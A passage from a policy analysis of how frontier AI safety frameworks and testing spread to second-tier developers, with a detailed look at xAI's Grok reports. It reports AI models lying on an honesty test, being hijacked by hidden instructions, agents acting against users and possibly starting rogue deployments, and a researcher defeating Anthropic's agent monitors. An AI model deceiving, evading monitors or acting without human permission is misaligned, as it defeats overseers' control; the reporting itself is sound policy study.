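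A further problem with a definition based on rank is that a model's danger depends on what it can do. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is still dangerous after a rival builds a better one. As the field advances, companies behind the leaders can build models stronger than any that existed in May 2024 and still fall outside the definition. A weaker model adds little risk when a stronger one is already available, but only if the stronger one is no better guarded, and a developer that lets anyone download its model weights has fewer ways to guard its model. Zhipu and Mistral have the least claim to be excused as companies behind the leaders, since the Future of Life Institute chose both for its index of nine leading AI companies.

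In its summary, IBM instead argues, in effect, that it already governs AI well, which may be true. But general governance deals mostly with everyday harms such as biased decisions and leaks of personal data, whereas the Seoul text required thresholds for severe risk and a promise not to develop a model that the company could not make safe. A customer may be able to use the summary to judge whether IBM's hiring software is fair, but not to find out at what point IBM would stop training a model.

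Disagreement about the risks is probably the most candid reason for not publishing a framework, and it seems to fit Mistral. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk and sometimes dismisses it. A company that thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated has a coherent reason not to spend staff time on capability thresholds, but much less reason to promise to publish them. The three Chinese companies may also defer to their government's rules.

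### Signing again

Mistral has since joined other AI agreements. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral and IBM among the companies that joined the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. On 9 November 2026 Mistral also joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted at the Élysée Palace. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, took part. By the time of the meeting, the framework that Mistral had promised in Seoul was 21 months overdue.

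The Paris Call does not require Mistral to publish that framework. Developers of advanced models promised to publicly disclose their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The commitments on model reports are firmer than those in the Seoul text, but they do not oblige a company to say in advance what level of danger would make it withhold a model. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the signatories had agreed no shared risk limits, and the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

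The Paris Call is also voluntary. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The repository could still prove him partly wrong, because if other signatories fill it with results and Mistral does not, Mistral's missing entries will be easier to see than its missing framework has been.

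Ten companies signed the Paris Call. Five had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of the eight Seoul signatories without a framework, only Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it.

The White House agreement of September 2026 had a different set of signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta, Nvidia and xAI are second-tier developers. The companies agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, give the staff who oversee it enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review reports on those controls. President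 Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

For Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had all published frameworks by March 2025, this was a promise about how to run safety work. None of the eight Seoul signatories without a published framework joined them in Washington, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both 2026 agreements. The outside evaluations could matter more than another document if the evaluators look at test results and release decisions. If they check only that the controls exist, the evaluations will probably change as little as the chemical industry's audits did.

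## How framework text and methods reached second-tier developers

The Paris deadline explains when most second-tier developers published a framework, but not where the text came from. Possible evidence of its source includes details that a company had no reason of its own to choose, and organisations that worked on more than one framework.

### Borrowed numbers and terms

Naver's framework contains the clearest borrowed detail. Naver published later in 2024 than Google DeepMind and promised to test its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. DeepMind's retesting rule has the same two numbers, and the Seoul text contains neither. However, Naver applied the sixfold threshold to performance instead of training compute. Compute can be measured, but performance has no natural unit, so it is hard to know when it has risen sixfold. Imitation under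 uncertainty should produce this kind of result, where a developer keeps a number but loses the reason for it. Naver does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it probably took the number from DeepMind's public document.

Amazon calls its limits "Critical Capability Thresholds", one word different from DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". The phrase very likely came from DeepMind, but how it reached Amazon is uncertain. Amazon and Google are both members of the Forum, so Amazon could have picked it up there, or it could have read DeepMind's website.

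Titles are weaker evidence. Of the nine second-tier documents METR lists, seven have "framework" in the title and none has "responsible scaling", the phrase METR and Anthropic introduced in 2023. The two governments asked for a "safety framework" in the Seoul text, so companies may have taken the word from them, although OpenAI and DeepMind also used it.

Measuring copying properly would require comparing the wording of each new framework with every earlier one, then discounting phrases that also appear in the Seoul text. The best-known comparisons examine the frameworks' content instead of their wording. METR listed the elements they share, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve of them against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

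Their scores suggest that companies copied selectively. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, while the median company scored 18%. The gap was widest in governance (who decides, who audits and who reports to the board), where the same comparison was 75% to 20%. Governance promises require no laboratory work and are easy to copy, so the text should have spread further than it did. Timing explains some of the gap, because six second-tier developers published in the same month and could hardly have copied one another. But Anthropic's policy had been public for more than a year, and Anthropic was still the only one of the twelve companies to describe a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

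### METR's templates

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for developers well behind the leaders. It starts with cheap tests. A company may treat its model as safe from catastrophic misuse if three things hold:

- The model scores below a chosen limit on general benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below separate limits on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
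- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR left the limits blank but supplied scores for comparison. On multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A company would set its own limit well below all of these.

If any of the three conditions fails, the company takes on heavier duties. It must run full dangerous capability evaluations, trying as hard to draw out the model's abilities as an attacker who had stolen the weights would. It must repeat them at least every six months and for any model trained with four times as much effective compute as the last one tested. If it cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt further frontier development. An outside organisation audits its compliance every year.

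Any framework that borrowed these rules would show signs of it, but the template came too late for some developers to use. METR cannot have finished it before December 2024, because it includes scores for o1 and refers to a paper that the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published that month. It also links to the August 2024 edition of METR's survey of common elements instead of the March 2025 edition, which suggests that METR wrote it around the time of the Paris summit. Magic and Naver had already published their frameworks. Only the seven frameworks that appeared in February and March 2025 could have drawn on the template, and perhaps not all of those.

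Magic had used the template's main device before METR published it. In its July 2024 policy, Magic promised a full system of dangerous capability evaluations once its models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that METR's template also lists. The dates rule out only the possibility that Magic copied the published template. METR may have advised Magic privately, learned from it, or reached the same idea independently.

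METR's second template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is more ambitious than its first. It draws mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and secondarily on what companies had already published. It is more specific than most company frameworks. For example, a model reaches the danger tier for cybersecurity when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities and watch for criminal use.

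The biological weapons tier instead turns leading developers' judgements into a rule that other companies can use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) might have reached the company's own threshold for biological risk. METR based its rule on those three decisions. If a new model performs about as well as those models on the same kinds of biology benchmark, its developer presumes that it has reached the threshold, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, indicates otherwise. A second-tier developer could use this rule without employing any biologists, but it would also inherit any mistake the leaders had made, whether they were too cautious or not cautious enough.

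METR last updated this example in August 2025, after all twelve companies on its list had published frameworks, so any influence on them would show only in later revisions. METR's earlier *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on a draft of the European code, also came out in French and Chinese. METR did not name its intended readers, but the signatories without a framework included one French company and three Chinese ones. None of the four is known to have published a full framework since, so a lack of sample wording was evidently not what held them back.

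A lack of citations would not show that nobody used METR's drafts, because METR released both versions of the example into the public domain and companies may copy from them without credit. METR calls the drafts illustrative, not recommendations, and invites AI developers to get in touch for help with their policies. The invitation does not show which developers, if any, asked for help.

### G42 and SaferAI

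G42 of Abu Dhabi is the best case for the view that a second-tier developer did not need the Forum. It is not a member, but its framework scored higher than those of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the comparison by Stelling and colleagues. The framework sorts safeguards into numbered levels, with one series for deployment and one for security, as DeepMind's first framework did. Companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to set safeguards but not to sort them into levels, so G42 or its advisers probably took the structure from DeepMind.

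SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, reportedly helped write G42's framework, though it is unclear how much of the text it contributed. If so, this is a case of safety practices spreading through professionals in the field. It would also explain how G42, which had no published framework in 2024, produced one of the stronger ones a few months later.

If SaferAI advised G42, the score would be harder to interpret, because SaferAI's staff carried out the comparison. Their criteria came from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, had proposed with others, drawing on aviation and nuclear power. A company that SaferAI advised would write down more of what SaferAI looks for. The high score would then be decent evidence that advice spread, but much weaker evidence that G42's policy is safer than Microsoft's. Stelling and colleagues published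 the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous. For the executive risk officer criterion, they gave G42 25%, the same as Cohere and Microsoft, because its policy mentioned a similar role without describing it.

One company's experience is not enough to show how much outside help matters in general. G42 must also have wanted a framework, since its neighbour, the Technology Innovation Institute, could have used the same templates and did not.

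### The Forum and the British government

In a statement Google published at the Forum's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he expected the Forum to play "a vital role in coordinating best practices and sharing research". Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI* described plans for a public library of solutions to support industry standards and a requirement that members join joint projects. These are the Forum's own aims, and measuring its success would require counting the companies outside its membership that had used the library.

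The Forum's main publication on what a framework should contain is an issue brief, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). It appeared before the Paris deadline, when seven second-tier developers still had to write their frameworks. METR recommends it, and Stelling and colleagues cite it for their summary of what frameworks usually cover: how a company finds and assesses risks, its thresholds, its safeguards, its conditions for pausing and who is in charge. Developers probably read the brief too.

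The separate influence of the Forum's brief is very hard to isolate. METR had published its own survey of common elements in August 2024, and the Seoul text already asked for most of the same things. A company that covered all the Forum's components could have taken them from any of the three. METR also refers readers of its list to the Forum's brief, so the non-profit may itself have spread the Forum's text.

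The British government acted earlier and on more companies. Before the 2023 Bletchley summit, it asked AI developers to publish their safety policies under headings it supplied, including "responsible capability scaling". Companies that had never considered such a policy then had to say something about it in public. The British and South Korean governments later turned the request into the Seoul Commitments. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also analysed what published frameworks had in common, as METR and the Forum did, but such analysis mostly passes on what others have written. The British government contributed more through its request, which reached companies that neither the Forum nor METR could oblige to do anything.

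The independent non-profits probably did more than the Forum to spread framework text to companies outside its membership. METR proposed the idea of these frameworks before any company had published a policy, wrote the only free template designed for weaker developers, and offered personal help. If the reports are right, SaferAI, another non-profit, helped G42, which is not a Forum member, and the Forum has no comparable case. But Naver's sixfold rule, Amazon's terminology and G42's levels all suggest a more direct route, in which companies read what a leading developer had published and borrowed from it.

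Testing methods may have spread differently. Forum members can privately discuss how to bring out a model's full abilities, and those discussions would not appear in a published framework. If they helped Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, the evidence should be in the tests those companies run on their models.

### What job candidates pass on

People who change employers take their methods with them. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. By September 2026 he was advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. His career links a non-profit, a government and a leading developer, but it does not show that similar moves brought methods to Cohere or Naver.

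Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that practices spread to companies even through job candidates who turn them down. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He thinks the effect is strong and that people underestimate it because it is decentralised.

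The mechanism is plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and a company that keeps losing them will ask why. But the evidence is thin. Amodei names no practice, company or date, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, because his justification for building frontier models depends partly on Anthropic improving other companies' practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice to please it, giving the company that lost them a false impression of how much recruits care.

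Even if Amodei is right, the effect should be uneven. Only companies that compete with Anthropic for the same people would be affected, and those are far more often OpenAI, Google, Meta and perhaps xAI than G42 or Naver. The effect would also favour practices that recruits can see and admire, such as a published policy, over dull ones like weight security.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

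On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a common standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that the three wanted to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By 4 December no established news outlet had reported a launch.

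The Authority would do more than the Forum. It would set rules for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and decide what qualifications independent auditors need. It would also define what the companies' existing voluntary promises mean in practice, according to Asianet Newsable. Those definitions could give outsiders a fixed reading of clauses like the Seoul pledge to test "as appropriate". The working group has not agreed whether the Authority should test models itself, which CAISI already does in part. METR founder Beth Barnes and Christiano were under consideration as scientific advisers, so METR's methods might reach the industry through a body that the leading developers control.

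Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. But FINRA's power comes from a law that in effect requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and a federal agency supervises it. The Authority would have neither such a law nor a federal supervisor, the same weakness as Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. The three companies first wanted federal oversight but gave it up when a draft executive order stalled.

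李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that relayed The Information's report, said that the working group had not settled the membership rules, including whether other developers may join. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would decide how capable is capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that competitors, particularly those that release their weights, would face a barrier because they would have to follow standards they had no part in writing. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to answer public worry.

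Meta is unlikely to be eager to coordinate on safety standards. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on them and wants each company to answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also publicly opposed the draft order.

Both of their companies did sign the White House agreement of September 2026, which for now gives second-tier developers a firmer place than the Authority does. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. When they met officials on 3 December, they agreed that by the end of 2026 each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and that by 31 January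 2027 it would have minimum standards for its internal controls, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended.

Few firms are qualified to audit a frontier model, so the signatories may well hire the same ones. An auditor that had audited Anthropic or Google would bring its questions and its standards for testing to Meta and xAI, whether or not either company joined the Authority.

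## What second-tier developers test and report about released models

Outsiders depend on model reports to check whether a company acted on its framework. A developer that takes these reports seriously does five things:

- It publishes the results of its dangerous capability evaluations, not just an assurance that it ran some.
- It compares the results with its own thresholds, since a score that triggers nothing is only a number.
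- It explains how testers drew out the model's full ability, for instance by switching off its refusals or giving it tools.
- It names an outside tester, who could object if the company misdescribed the findings.
- It publishes on the day of release, because a later report may describe a product that has since changed.

Several second-tier developers have promised some testing or reporting. Microsoft said it would publish each model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk classification, and retest models at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues scored its commitments on reporting results at 64%, the same as OpenAI's. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Meta committed to documents such as model cards but gave less detail about the risk information these would contain. Mistral has no full safety framework and has published no thresholds to compare test results against.

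The wording of a framework cannot show whether these companies kept their promises for their latest models. xAI's record can be examined more closely, because the company has issued reports on at least seven models since August 2025 and critics have checked some of them against its own policy. xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Its record cannot represent those of the other companies, but it shows what can happen between making a promise and releasing a model.

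### Grok 4 and the draft thresholds

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework for future models that it was not yet developing. The draft listed six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for weapons and hacking, with an example limit for each (xAI, 2025). xAI released its Grok 4 model in July and published results for five of the six benchmarks in August.

| Benchmark | Task | Example limit in the draft | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 |
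|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in a virology laboratory | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% (experts) | 47% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing a laboratory protocol | 50% | 79% (experts) | Not reported |
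| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (best model in 2024) | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

These scores are for the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to software developers. The version in its consumer apps scored even higher on the virology test, at 71%.

AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, claims in its critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that Grok 4's cyber results exceeded the draft's limits. The figures support this, with Grok 4 scoring about 1.4 times the example limit on Cybench and 1.6 times on WMDP-Cyber. It also exceeded the limits on all three biology tests, scoring four times the limit on the virology test, more than twice on BioLP-bench, and about 1.3 times on WMDP-Bio.

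This does not prove that xAI broke a rule. The draft listed its thresholds as "X%", with numbers given only as examples, and xAI said it would set the real ones later. It is also unclear whether the limits applied to a model's raw ability or to its behaviour with safeguards on. xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the thresholds, which suggests it meant to test the model with safeguards on, but it measured Grok 4 with safeguards removed. GPT-4, a model from 2023, had already exceeded two of the example limits, so if they applied to raw ability, xAI would have been treating GPT-4 as too dangerous to release without further protection.

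The tests also differ in detail. The draft said the virology test includes images, but xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions. The draft's comparison score on Cybench counted a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and xAI did not say how many attempts Grok 4 had. The better criticism of xAI is that it committed to turning its placeholders into thresholds and then removed most of them.

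### A report six weeks late

xAI had promised an updated framework within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May 2025, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings. In July it released Grok 4 without a model report. xAI said it had run tests internally, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, so for six weeks the public had the company's word and no results.

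xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, the same date as the final framework. xAI disclosed its dangerous capability results, including unflattering ones. It acknowledged that the model far exceeded human experts on biology tests and called this its area of highest concern. It did not compare the scores with any threshold. It switched off the safeguards for these tests and gave the model tools for the hacking challenges, but described no extra training to bring out dangerous skills, such as OpenAI had planned in its first framework. Nor did it test for help with nuclear or radiological weapons. It reasoned that governments restrict both the information and the materials.

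According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of xAI's report on Grok 4 credited the cyber testing to Britain's AI Security Institute, but xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or altering the date on the document. xAI kept the conclusion that third-party tests showed Grok 4 to be less able than a human professional to carry out a complete cyberattack. Nobody outside xAI has explained the deletion. It matters because xAI relied on the tester's finding when it decided that Grok 4 needed no special protection against hacking beyond its general policy of refusing criminal requests.

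Because of the delay, xAI tested refusals on the version of Grok 4 that customers had in August, which had new instructions to decline harmful requests. xAI reported that this version answered between 0% and 1% of such requests, even when testers tried to trick it. AI Lab Watch said that the July version had no meaningful guardrails. The August results can't confirm or refute that, because xAI ran the tests after adding the instructions.

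AI Lab Watch also questioned the August figures. About a week after the report came out, Grok 4 still complied when asked for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it later stopped. The figures probably didn't reflect this because xAI's test questions showed a clear intent to commit a crime, which a plain request for a recipe does not. The filters xAI described should still have caught the request, since they were supposed to cover chemicals banned under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One person's attempts are weaker evidence than thousands of test questions, but a single success shows that the filters have a gap.

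### What xAI put in place of the thresholds

xAI's final framework (2025) kept two numerical limits, both on how the finished product behaves. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of lying on MASK, an honesty test, must be below 50%.

The biology limit is defensible, because a developer that assumes its model is dangerous and keeps strong safeguards on permanently no longer needs a capability threshold to trigger them. Safety then depends on how well the safeguards work against people who keep trying to get around them. AI Lab Watch objected that a fixed list of questions cannot measure this, because a user who finds one working trick can use it every time. xAI did not say whether the 1 in 20 limit applied to users who try such tricks.

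The argument does not apply to hacking, for which xAI set no limit on either ability or answers. The framework still described Cybench and the other hacking questions as tests that xAI uses, but it stated no consequence for any score on them.

xAI weakened other promises too. In the draft, it promised to have qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards and to notify the police immediately of an imminent catastrophe. The final version, six months later, dropped the first promise and said only that the company "may" do the second. Stelling and colleagues found no explanation for these changes and lowered several of xAI's scores because of them. The final version was more precise in one respect. xAI worked with specialists from organisations including SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a think tank, to identify five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory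 methods, and promised to block detailed help with each.

xAI's record on security bears on the prediction that companies are most sincere in adopting the practices that protect their own business. In February xAI wrote that it intended to have security good enough to stop a determined thief without state backing, and by August it wrote that it had such security. It gave no evidence, and AI Lab Watch did not believe it. On the day xAI made the claim, news broke that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. A week later its founder, Elon Musk, said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Neither incident shows that anyone could steal the weights, but if an engineer could copy all the code, that casts doubt on the security around the weights too.

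### Borrowed tests

The Grok 4 report is also evidence of how testing methods spread. xAI measured persuasion with MakeMeSay, an OpenAI test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. It used Anthropic's test of whether a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. It ran the hacking challenges on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Most of the other tests came from published academic work.

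A company outside the Forum could therefore learn these methods by reading and downloading published material. This case of diffusion is better documented than most because xAI cited its sources. The ready-made tests spread, and benchmarks, like paragraphs of a framework, are easy to copy. In the Grok 4 report, xAI described none of the harder work, such as training a model to be as harmful as possible, running laboratory trials with novices and testing safeguards against persistent attackers. AI Lab Watch thought that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much better on evaluations, partly because they also tried to measure whether their models could automate AI research or scheme against their developers.

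### The limit that xAI broke

Six days after publishing its final framework, xAI issued a report on its programming model Grok Code Fast 1. The model lied in 71.9% of cases on the honesty test, above the framework's limit of 50%.

MASK asks a model the same question twice. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The test then asks the question without the role. If the model's answer in the role contradicts what it appears to believe, the answer counts as a lie. Grok 4 met xAI's limit with a lie rate of 43%. Evasive answers and refusals do not count as lies, so even a model that meets the limit may answer honestly much less than half the time.

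xAI did not say outright that it had exceeded its limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), it argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that the honesty result was no serious concern because people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the framework made no exception for weaker models or particular uses. The Information then reported the breach, quoting Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, as saying that xAI was trying to violate its policy "quietly". AI Lab Watch said that xAI had not replied to its original critique.

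xAI released a model that had crossed its own limit, which counts heavily against substantive adoption. The breach is much weaker evidence of danger. AI Lab Watch considers the honesty limit almost meaningless, since a model that writes misleading zoo advertisements on request is not thereby plotting against anyone. xAI's excuse may even be right about the risk. But a company that thought its limit was badly designed could have changed it openly, and xAI had written this one less than a week earlier.

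### Later Grok reports

xAI has published more since then. In September 2025 xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) recorded tests that the company said it had run before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November with results for the filter on restricted biology questions. Two benchmarks run through these reports. AgentHarm measures how often a model completes malicious tasks when it can use tools and act in several steps. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack the model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Lower is safer on both.

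| Model | Report | AgentHarm: malicious tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 17% | 27% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 8–10% | 0–3% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 4–14% | 1–5% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 30% | 33% |

The ranges cover versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives these two results for only one of the model's two versions, and xAI had by then relabelled the AgentHarm measure, so the rows may not be strictly comparable. Still, the rise from 2% to 33% in successful hijackings is too large for a change of label to explain. Grok 4.20 answered almost no forbidden requests in ordinary conversation, but its safeguards were much weaker when it could act on a user's behalf, where a more capable model can do more damage.

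This decline is visible only because xAI kept publishing unfavorable results. A company interested only in appearances would have dropped the tests. However, the August 2025 framework set no limit for either benchmark, so a bad score did not require the company to act.

The range of tests has also grown. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk's company, by then calling itself SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on whether the model speeds up AI research, which the Grok 4 report did not cover. For Grok 4.6, the company listed four tests of hacking ability and at least five of biological and chemical knowledge, up from two and four for Grok 4. It also replaced its framework in December 2025 and again in June 2026. At least on paper, it now does much more than it did for Grok 4.

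SpaceXAI has also explained why it does not want stronger refusals in biology. It argues that a model that turns away legitimate scientists makes outbreaks harder to detect, and it rates this risk as equal to that of helping an attacker. Over-cautious filters do cause harm, and a developer that ignored this would refuse far too much. But helping an attacker is harder to undo, because a researcher Grok refuses can consult a colleague or another model, while nobody can recall a pathogen.

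### A leading developer's report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic made an argument about catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models, whereas xAI reports on one model at a time. METR (2026) reviewed the section on models that automate research and development, then published an updated review with an appendix on the differences between the two versions. The update anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match.

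| | xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Anthropic, risk report (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One released model | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Outside body | Unnamed after xAI edited the report | METR, named |
| Outsider's own published account | None linked to the report | Original and updated reviews |
| Timing | Six weeks after release | METR's review came out in May |

Anthropic's advantage is mostly in the second and third rows. Readers who doubt its account of automated research can read METR's assessment, including where METR changed its mind, whereas readers of the Grok 4 report have to trust xAI's summary of an anonymous test. The outside review of Anthropic's report was not especially quick, though, as METR published it about three months after the report.

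Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and try to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the software had also monitored the researcher's own notes.

### Who let METR in

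METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, went further than any single company's document by examining the most capable models that companies were using internally in February and March, and non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counted 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

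The four participants were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and Meta was the only second-tier developer among them. Amazon, another Forum member, had earlier worked with METR on a pilot risk assessment but was not in the 2026 report. METR says xAI has given it access to models and free usage for its research, which is much less co-operation than opening internal systems to inspection.

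METR's list of its evaluations of individual models is even more lopsided. METR did twelve of the evaluations in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Another three cover Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement. The list includes no models from Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, Nvidia, G42 or xAI.

The Forum probably does not deserve credit for this pattern. METR chooses which models to assess, and a group worried about catastrophic risk will start with the most capable ones, which happen to come from Forum members. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, so price cannot have kept smaller developers away, but its staff can do only a limited number. Meta's participation is still some evidence of its conduct. It let outsiders see internal models and information that no public document would have contained,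 even though its chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

### G42's promised audit

G42 made one of the strongest promises of any developer about outside checks. Its framework provides for a yearly external audit of its compliance, and for internal reports on its capability evaluations to a governance board and senior executives at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90% on external review, compared with 75% for Anthropic.

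G42 received that score for promising audits, and the score doesn't show whether any took place. The company published its framework in February 2025, so by December 2026 it should have completed at least one annual audit and three rounds of internal reports. A letter from the auditor, naming the firm and the period it examined, would confirm that an audit took place. Without one, the promise is weak evidence of what G42 does in practice.

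In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, companies outside the leading group hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One possible explanation is that they face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious documents easier to publish. G42's audit has a further limitation, because it would test compliance with the company's own rules. If none of G42's models had come near a threshold, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance and the public would learn very little.

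### Tests that stay inside the company

A developer may test more than it publishes. xAI said it had tested Grok 4 before it published any results, and it may well have had some of those results in July. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could be dangerous, and the Seoul text lets signatories withhold it, so even a careful developer may publish a report with little detail.

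Published reports can also mislead by understating, and the best example comes from a leading developer. In late 2026 METR compared Anthropic's August public risk report with the private version and about eleven weeks of internal data. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the public report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions also limited what METR could tell the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that disclosing what drives the acceleration would give others a road map.

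If a careful reader could not have learned this from a leading developer's documents, second-tier developers' documents deserve at least as much suspicion. They also leave out models that a company uses only internally. METR argues that periodically checking a whole company is a much more promising way to judge whether its AI might act against the company than examining each model when it goes on sale.

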